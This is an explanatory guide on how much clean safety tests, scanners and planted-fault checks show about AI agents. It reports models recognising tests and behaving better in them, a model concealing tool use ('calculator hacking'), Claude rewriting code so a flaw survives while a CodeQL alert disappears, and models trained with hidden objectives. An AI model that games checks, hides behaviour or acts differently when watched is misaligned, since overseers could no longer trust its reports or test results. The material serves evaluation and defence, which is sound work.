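False alarms often make clean results rarer without making them much weaker evidence of safety. Yang and colleagues compared their own scanner, SkillGate, with a static one called ClawVet. ClawVet missed 11% of the malicious skills and flagged half of the benign ones. SkillGate missed 23% and flagged 1%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is nearly the same for both, 0.22 for ClawVet and 0.23 for SkillGate. A company with a single skill to check could use either, but a registry that blocked whatever ClawVet flagged would lose half of its benign skills.

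Of the scanners Guo and colleagues tested, Sentry's full mode gives the strongest clean result, but it also flags many sound skills. If 50 of 1,000 skills are malicious, it flags 49 of them and about 223 sound ones, so someone has to review about 272 skills to find the 49. Guo and colleagues note that scanners that use language models tend to flag sound skills that install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access tokens. A release skill may well do all three, so the company should expect a scanner to flag it even if it is harmless.

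Reviewers' mistakes then add to the scanner's. Suppose reviewers correctly clear every false alarm from Sentry's scanner but also wrongly clear one in ten of the malicious skills it flags. The combined miss rate would rise from 1.6% to 11.5%, and the likelihood ratio for a pass would rise from 0.02 to about 0.11. A skill with a 5% prior probability of being malicious would have a 0.6% probability after passing, instead of 0.1%. Most of that remaining risk would come from the reviewers' mistakes.

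Some findings that count as false alarms in a test for malice still correctly identify weaknesses. Mecca and colleagues ran their scanner on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal, and it flagged 45. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses but saw no sign of malice.

Running a scan again to clear a false alarm also gives malicious skills another chance to pass, because language models can change their verdict. SkillGate flagged 7, 24 and 20 of the same 1,500 benign skills in three runs. Suppose a scanner misses 10% of malicious skills and flags 30% of sound ones, independently on each run. A clean result on the first run has a likelihood ratio of 0.14. If the company allows up to three runs and accepts the first clean one, 27% of malicious skills get through and the ratio roughly doubles to 0.28. The company should therefore record every run, including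 those that reported a problem.

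## Working out what a run of clean dynamic tests shows

To find out how often its agent does harm in ordinary use, the company runs it on 520 release tasks in a sandbox copy of its code and sees no unauthorised deletions. If the runs are independent, the company can calculate how likely an agent with a given failure rate would be to complete all 520 without one. Applying the result to real use requires a further assumption, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

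### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on one run. It completes one run without failing with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs with probability

**chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)^n**

A common way to put an upper limit on p is to find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

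**upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

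For 520 clean runs, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. An agent with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That probability would depend on how likely each failure rate was thought to be before the tests.

Over a million uses, a failure rate of 0.57% would produce about 5,700 failures. The 520 clean runs can't rule that out, but 5,700 is an upper limit and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. It recommends stating what one believed before the test and using the whole range of uncertainty in those calculations. The expected number of failures depends heavily on that starting belief. It is about 1,900 in a million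 uses if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, and about 960 under another common default, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule becomes even more pessimistic when someone combines several limits. Suppose a release has five steps and the agent completes 520 clean tests of each. The 95% limit for each step is 0.57%, and adding the five limits gives 2.9% for the whole release. But if the five true rates added up to 2.9%, the chance of a clean record on all 2,600 tests would be about one in three million. The correct 95% limit for the sum is still 0.57%.

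### How often an unsafe agent passes

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 59.4% chance of completing 520 runs without a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calls this false certification. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 entries, so the problem affects published safety tests as well as those run by small companies.

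The table gives the number of clean runs needed to meet two standards. The first keeps the chance of false certification below 5%. The second is based on how far a clean record shifts the odds between the stated failure rate and a rate half as high.

| Failure rate | Runs for a false certification chance below 5% | Clean runs to halve the odds | Clean runs to divide the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
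| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is more than enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 100. A clean result on all 2,100 would also more than halve the odds that an agent fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but an agent with that rate would still have a 12% chance of passing.

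These calculations use the same odds formula as for a scanner. The chance that an unsafe agent has a clean record is the test's miss rate, and the chance that an acceptable agent has one is its specificity. If the unsafe agent fails at rate p and the acceptable one at rate q, then

**likelihood ratio of n clean runs = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))^n**

The company's limit was one unauthorised deletion per 10,000 release tasks. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is exactly at the limit.

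| Clean runs | Miss rate | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.63 | 6.5% |
| 2,995 | 5.0% | 74.1% | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 0.0001 | 0.001% |

Ten thousand clean runs would settle which failure rate the agent has, but an agent with the acceptable rate would complete that many without a failure only 37% of the time. A company that rejects any agent after a single failure will therefore reject many good ones. One failure in 10,000 runs is still strong evidence for the lower rate, since it divides the odds of the higher rate by about 800. The company should still investigate the failure, because its cause may be more serious than a single failure would suggest.

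This kind of test can't provide much evidence about very rare failures. Kaur assumes that a tester can afford at most 100,000 runs. A clean record of that length would at least halve the odds that the agent has a given failure rate rather than half that rate, but only if the given rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Below that, a larger benchmark of the same kind can't help unless the budget grows too. Replacing the lower rate in the comparison with zero would move the threshold only to about 1 in 144,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of catastrophic harm is that rare, since hardly anyone has measured the rates.

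The boundary depends on what the testers count as a failure. If the company also counts every time the agent prepares to delete a branch without asking, it will record more failures and need fewer runs to measure their rate. But it then has to assume that these near misses predict actual deletions. A tester who actively searches for failures may also learn more from each trial than one who runs a fixed list of tests.

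### Why similar prompts count for less

The formula treats every run as independent, but testers often write a few tasks and reword each one many times. If the agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than a new task would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With m runs in each group of similar prompts and a correlation of ρ between the results within a group,

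**effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

A ρ of 0 means that the result on one version of a task gives no information about the results on the others, and a ρ of 1 means that all versions of a task have the same result. Suppose the company's 520 runs came from 52 tasks, each in ten versions.

| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Design effect | Effective runs | Approximate upper limit |
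|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.8% |

The limits are rough because the correction is approximate. The correction also needs a value for ρ, and estimating ρ requires comparing failures across groups. A clean record has no failures, so the company would have to take ρ from other tests or try several values.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's description of its Claude 2 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each, for a total of 1,640. It reported that four prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. About half the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so answers to the same prompt were clearly not independent.

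Repeating one prompt can reveal harmful answers to it that a single run misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

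Even thousands of clean repeats of one request may be weak evidence about a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who sampled the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. If the number of runs is fixed, the company should therefore use most of them on different tasks.

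### Linking the tests to real use

Even 520 fully independent clean runs put an upper limit on the failure rate only for tasks like those in the test. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong branch whenever two branches have nearly identical names. If the test tasks never include such a pair, the agent will pass every time, however many tests the company runs. If such pairs turn up in 30% of real releases, the agent will fail in that 30%. More generally, Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

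If no kind of task is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. With a k of 5, the limit of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. This assumption is hard to defend for tasks nobody thought of, because a kind of task that is missing from the tests makes k infinite.

Published tests can differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real requests. The comparison doesn't measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, which was their designers' aim.

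OpenAI has tried to make the link by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After each release, the researchers ran the same count on real traffic to check their forecasts.

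The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's did about as well overall.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

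Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on outside systems that change. In a separate test on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools' responses and a second try to tell simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

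The company could do something similar on a small scale by replaying its past releases in a sandbox. That would link the tests to work it has already done, but it wouldn't cover new kinds of release. A replay is also likely to miss failures that are rare relative to its size. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

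### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Safety-critical software can require failure rates too low for testing alone to confirm. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies the expected wait would be 114 years.

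Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. They show that if an observer starts with no information about the failure rate and a system then runs for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run at least as long again before it fails. Applied to separate runs, their result is approximately

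**chance that the next m runs are clean = n ÷ (n + m)**

After 520 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 520 are also clean and about a 1 in 1,900 chance that the next million are.

An observer who starts out more confident will end up more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

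A fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. So if the company rewrites its agent's instructions after a bad deletion, it can't simply add the earlier clean runs to the new ones.

Adding a second system as a check doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent and a monitor that each failed once in 10,000 tasks would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Showing that two systems rarely fail together therefore requires testing for joint failures directly, which takes as many runs as testing a single system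 for an equally rare failure.

The company's task is easier than certifying an aircraft because its limit is 1 in 10,000 and it can run many sandboxes at once. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their standard, while one that handles a single input a month would need 16 days. An agent that prepares a few releases a week is closer to the once-a-month system, but an agent with millions of users, or one that could cause a disaster with a single mistake, is closer to the ten-a-second system.

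### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The arguments from 1993 treat each run as a pass or a failure. Tests of language models can provide more information, because the models usually generate words by sampling at random according to probabilities. Researchers can sometimes measure how probable a harmful answer was even when the model didn't give it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures among far more prompts than they test. The method has four steps:

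1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular bad answer from the model's word probabilities.
2. They keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. They convert those probabilities to a scale on which the highest values should follow a straight line as the number of prompts grows by successive factors of ten. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes.
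4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10^−6) chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

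In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so evaluators still need to show that the test prompts reflect real use.

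Measuring very small probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by deliberately making an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers far more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less probable it is from the original model. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less probable from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

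The company probably rents its model and can't alter it, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most severe behaviour, generates similar prompts and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next of three increasingly strict thresholds, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

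Finding out what rare failures look like is even harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tests methods that try to produce typical examples of a rare behaviour. Even when a simple text pattern defined the behaviour, none of the methods was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do. No training method from earlier research beat a simple baseline that samples until it finds real examples and then trains the model on them.

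This research gets more information from each run than counting passes and failures does, but it doesn't refute the older argument. A forecast replaces some of the missing runs with an assumption about how the worst cases grow, and that assumption is reliable only where someone has checked it. Jones and colleagues checked theirs on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Butler and Finelli had already objected to this kind of extrapolation because experiments can test a failure model only at failure rates high enough to observe. A forecast for 100,000 uses therefore deserves more trust than one for 10 billion.

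### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it, which would make a clean record weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They showed a separate copy of the model the full record of a session and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and, separately, for any reasoning about how people might be overseeing or grading it.

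| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated in its reasoning that it was in a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about oversight or grading (alignment tests only) | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The top row measures whether the model can identify a test when asked, which doesn't show that it was thinking about tests while it worked. The other rows come closer to measuring that, but they miss any recognition the model didn't write down.

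Recognition matters for a clean result only if it changes what the model does. Let s be the probability that an unsafe agent recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. The miss rate is then

**miss rate = s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n**

More runs shrink only the second part, so the miss rate can't fall below s. If s is 20%, even an unlimited number of clean runs can't bring a starting probability of 10% below 2.2%. An assessor can't get s from the table, because a model may recognise nearly every test and behave the same in all of them. The assessor therefore has to try several values of s.

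The company can make its tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues read the model's explanations and found that it mostly recognised tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In their simulations based on real conversations, all three signs of recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A clean result from replaying the company's own past releases should therefore be more trustworthy than one from the same number of tasks written specially for the test.

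## Planting known faults to test the checks

Replaying past releases makes the company's tests more realistic, but it doesn't show how often those tests would miss a real fault. The company can estimate that by planting faults on purpose and counting how many its checks find. Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, so the checks may miss a larger share of real faults than of planted ones.

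### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test passes on the original program but fails on a mutant, it has detected, or "killed", that mutant.

Suppose the company's release script contains this rule:

```
if failed_tests > 0:
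    stop_release()
```

The company checks the rule with two tests. In one, nothing has failed and the release should go ahead. In the other, five things have failed and the release should stop. A mutation tool might try four changes to the condition.

| Mutant | Effect | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `failed_tests >= 0` | Every release stops | Yes, by the test with no failures |
| `failed_tests < 0` | No release ever stops | Yes, by the test with five failures |
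| `failed_tests > 1` | A release with one failure goes ahead | No |
| `failed_tests >= 1` | None, because the count is a whole number | Set aside |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original, so no test could detect it and it shouldn't count against the tests. The mutation score is therefore

**mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)**

The score here is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The company can also tell from the undetected mutant that it lacks a test with exactly one failure, which would raise the score to 100%.

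Equivalent mutants are rarely this easy to recognise, and no automatic procedure can identify all of them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and nobody notices, tests that detect all 90 real faults will score only 90%.

Good test sets for ordinary code score about that high. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* reports that tests written by people detected 88.3% of mutants, and tests from ten language-model configurations detected 90.2% to 96.2%.

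A score also depends heavily on who plants the faults, so the same tests could look strong or nearly useless depending on which faults the company chose. Kiele and colleagues took short programming problems that came with a few tests each and had five language models write one faulty solution per problem. They then used a far larger set of tests to confirm which faults were real. When the models could see the original tests and had to get past them, 87.7% of their solutions on one benchmark had real faults that those tests missed. The figure was 12.2% when the models couldn't see the tests, and 4.4% for a standard tool that makes changes by fixed rules.

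### Mutating an agent

Changing symbols in code would leave an agent's written instructions untested. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines four classes of mutation for agents. The examples apply these classes to the company's release agent.

| Class | Kinds of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder instructions, add irrelevant text, drop an instruction | "Ask for approval before publishing" disappears |
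| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, put misleading text in a description | The agent loses the tool that runs the software's tests |
| Model | Swap in a similar model or an older version | A cheaper, older model prepares the release |
| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, reorder passages | The second half of the release notes is missing |

Some of these changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should not affect how a good agent behaves, but removing its approval rule should. The company therefore needs to know which mutants its tests detect as well as how many.

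Random behaviour complicates the meaning of "detected". An unaltered agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so one failure by a mutant proves little. Bhardwaj's method runs the original and the mutant many times and counts the mutant as detected if any test scenario shows one of these differences:

- the overall verdict changes, for example from pass to fail
- the pass rates differ by at least a chosen amount, and by more than chance would readily explain
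- some other measure of behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses, shifts by more than chance would readily explain

Suppose the original agent passes 48 of 50 runs and a mutant passes 40. If the mutation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear only about 3% of the time, so the mutant counts as detected under the usual 5% threshold. If the results were 47 and 43, that probability would be about 32%, and the tests would have missed the mutant.

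Using many scenarios creates false detections. With a 5% threshold and 20 independent scenarios, a mutant identical to the original would have up to a 64% chance of counting as detected. The company can check for this by including a few unaltered copies among the mutants. If those copies also count as detected, it needs a stricter threshold.

Excluding equivalent mutants is also harder with agents. Bhardwaj presumes a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs show no significant difference. He acknowledges that a mutant with a subtle fault could meet this rule, and excluding that mutant would make the score too high.

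### Tests that miss loosened restrictions

AgentAssay's four classes don't alter the rules for how several agents work together. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in those rules. In each of their ten workflows, several agents hand tasks to one another and may use only some tools. The faults in the 1,084 mutants include missing handoffs, broken tools and loosened restrictions. The researchers built three small test sets to imitate common practice, and ran every test three times on the original workflow and on each mutant it might detect.

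| Test set | Faults that changed handoffs, tool use or blocked calls | Faults that allowed a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents within two handoffs of the start | 71.7% detected | 55.9% detected |
| A random 10% of possible tests | 48.8% detected | 40.1% detected |
| One or two basic tests per agent | 56.0% detected | 50.3% detected |

Even the best of these sets missed 44% of the faults that allowed a forbidden call, so a clean result from it could at most divide the odds of such a fault by about 2.3. The tests mostly asked agents to do their jobs, and an agent doing its job seldom tries a tool it isn't supposed to have. A fourth set, which also tried to provoke every forbidden call, detected all of these faults, but this was guaranteed because the study counted only faults that some test in the full set could detect. The comparison is still a good reason for the company to write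 tests that ask the release agent to do something forbidden, such as deleting a branch without approval.

The study counted a fault as detected by a test only if it appeared in at least two of three runs. This rule avoids counting random variation as a fault, but it can miss occasional harm. If a loosened restriction leads to a forbidden call in 30% of runs, the call will appear in at least two of three runs only 22% of the time, but in at least one run 66% of the time, so the company should count a single occurrence of a forbidden action as a detection.

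### Planting faults to test a scanner

A mutation score for the company's test runs doesn't measure how well its scanners work. Test runs can detect a planted fault only if it changes what the agent does, whereas a scanner examines the agent's files. To test a scanner, the company should plant the kinds of flaws the scanner is meant to report, and count a flaw as detected only if a finding points to it. The company should also run the scanner on the same files without the flaws to measure false alarms.

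Researchers were mutating programs to test security analyzers by 2018, when Bonett and colleagues planted data leaks in artificial Android apps. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) notes that such studies count the defects they find in analyzers. These counts can help developers repair an analyzer, but they don't give users a miss rate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planted bugs in real programs for an exercise that ran from 2018 to 2023. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) explains that real programs contain unknown bugs and too few known ones for good statistics, while small artificial programs are too simple. The researchers therefore added 26 bugs to the network analysis program Wireshark, which already had 49 known ones, and wrote or collected inputs that triggered most of the 75. They also compared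 each analyzer's results on flawed and repaired code.

Their experience shows how planting can go wrong. One bug can stop the program before it reaches another, so they had to check that each new bug didn't hide an earlier one. In Sakai, a learning management system, all 30 planted bugs used an unsafe way of building database queries, and all 30 repaired versions used a safe one. An analyzer could tell them apart by the method alone, without working out whether the program had checked the user's input. In the database program SQLite, 26 of 30 planted bugs depended on a single variable that no attacker could control.

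### Rewriting flawed code to see whether the alert survives

Cao and colleagues used real flaws rather than artificial ones. They took 172 paths from untrusted data to a dangerous operation that CodeQL had flagged in published JavaScript packages. For each path, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the alert but not CodeQL's internal rules. The model made three separate attempts to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the alert disappeared and the change looked like routine maintenance. The researchers checked every attempt by hand and tested each success further to find out why CodeQL had stopped detecting the path.

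| Attempts per flaw | Flaws for which at least one rewrite removed the alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 26.2% |

For comparison, the same model tidied the same functions without seeing the alert or knowing about the flaw, and none of those 516 rewrites removed an alert. CodeQL therefore seems robust to ordinary tidying, but much less so to edits aimed at the alert. All 70 successful rewrites exploited gaps in how CodeQL models a program, mostly in library functions it already partly covers. A newer release also missed all 70.

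This matters to the company if a coding assistant edits a script until the scan comes back clean. Suppose the assistant's edits have a 50% chance of fixing a flaw, and a fix always removes the alert. If edits that leave the flaw in place remove the alert as often as in the study, a clean scan after one edit lowers the probability that the flaw remains from 50% to 12%. If the assistant can make up to three edits and stop at the first clean scan, the probability falls only to 21%. The study told the model to keep the flaw, so an assistant that is trying to fix it may do better. Cao and colleagues recommend confirming a fix with a test that tries to exploit the flaw or by tracing the data by hand.

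Adding more scanners would still leave many faults undetected. ODGen, a separately built analyzer, also missed 32 of the 43 successful rewrites for which the comparison was possible. In a comparison that added a third scanner, all three missed 16 of 30 rewrites. These comparisons mostly involve one kind of flaw, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, and the figures may differ for other flaws or languages.

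### What finding 40 out of 40 shows

Suppose the company plants 40 different faults in copies of its release skill, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous, and its scanner finds all 40. The scanner's miss rate on such faults could still be above zero, with a 95% upper limit of 7.2% by the calculation used for a run of clean tests.

If the scanner also leaves 90% of sound skills unflagged, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is at most 0.072 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.08. A 5% starting probability then falls to about 0.4% or lower. Other results would give these limits.

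| Planted faults found | Upper limit on miss rate | Likelihood ratio, at most | Probability of a problem after a clean scan, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| 38 of 40 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| 40 of 40 | 7.2% | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 300 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.06% |

These limits hold only if the planted faults differ from one another, because near-identical faults provide less evidence, just as reworded test tasks do. Whoever plants the faults also shouldn't choose them by reading the scanner's list of rules.

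### Why error seeding returns zero after a clean scan

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed a method for this in the early 1970s, known as error seeding. It assumes that testers find the same share of real faults as of planted ones, so

**estimated real faults = real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found**

If testers find 30 of 40 planted faults and 6 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 6 × 40 ÷ 30 = 8, which leaves 2 unfound.

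The method fails when testers find no real faults, as in a clean scan. Its estimate is a multiple of the number of real faults found, so when that number is zero, it estimates that none remain, whether the scanner found 1 of the 40 planted faults or 39.

An upper limit on the number of real faults makes better use of the same data. If a scanner finds each fault independently with probability s, the chance that it misses all of N real faults is (1 − s)^N. For a scanner that found 30 of 40 planted faults, s is about 75%. It would miss all three of three real faults only 1.6% of the time, so the 95% upper limit after a clean scan is two. For a scanner that found 1 of 40, s is about 2.5% and the limit is 118. Both limits treat the measured s as exact, which is a poor assumption for the scanner that found only one planted fault.

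### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

All of these calculations assume that a check finds real faults as often as planted ones. The NIST exercise is strong evidence against relying on that assumption. Among analyzers that found any bugs in Wireshark, the average analyzer found 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the existing ones. No analyzer found a larger share of the existing bugs than of the planted ones. One found 42% of the planted bugs and 2% of the existing ones, and another found 31% of the planted bugs and none of the existing ones.

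Delaitre and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the planted bugs being simpler on average. They also planted some bugs that were too hard to be useful. Nine of the pointer errors in Wireshark followed a pattern that an analyzer can barely distinguish from correct code. The analyzers ran in 2018 and 2019, so the rates are out of date, but a current scanner could show a similar gap.

Newer methods plant faults that more closely resemble real bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of real bugs from similar code and trained the models on mutants (planted faults) that behaved like real bugs. They then checked, for 1,991 real Java bugs, whether the tests that exposed each bug also detected its mutants. The tests did so for 92.6% of the bugs with the new method, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% with two earlier methods.

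The same study's results are less encouraging on a stricter measure, the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail because of a mutant with those that fail because of the real bug. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no tests. If the mutant and the bug each make four tests fail, and two of those tests are the same, it is 0.5. The new method averaged 0.38, up from 0.26 for the better of the earlier methods, so a typical mutant still behaves quite differently from the bug it stands in for.

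There is even less evidence about agents. Bhardwaj proves that a high mutation score implies the checks have a good chance of catching real faults, but the proof assumes that complex faults are linked to the simple ones that the mutations represent. Bhardwaj notes that nobody has tested this assumption at scale for changes to prompts and tools.

If the planted faults don't closely resemble real ones, the company can allow for this in the same way as for a scan that read only part of a skill. Suppose that only 80% of real faults are like the planted ones, and that the scanner finds 92.8% of those (the lower limit after finding 40 out of 40 planted faults) but none of the others. It would miss 26% of real faults, and a clean scan would lower a 5% starting probability to about 1.5%. If only half of real faults were like the planted ones, the probability would fall only to about 3%. If the scanner's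 performance dropped as much on real faults as the average analyzer's did on Wireshark, the probability would be about 4%, only slightly below the starting 5%.

When planted faults are easy to find, a miss is more informative than a detection. A scanner that misses obvious faults is unlikely to find subtle ones of the same kind, so a small, crude set can be enough to reject it. Accepting a scanner requires planted faults that are as hard to find as real ones. Several scanners had very different miss rates on the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues generated than on those from public sources, so results on planted faults may not carry over to real ones.

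### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also plant the fault in the model itself by training it to have a known bad behaviour. They then ask auditors to find the behaviour without telling them what it is. Such a model can serve as a positive control, which shows whether a test can detect the problem at all.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained one model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data. The company would be in the same position if it rents its model. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result is closer to four attempts to find one planted fault than to a 75% detection rate for hidden objectives in general.

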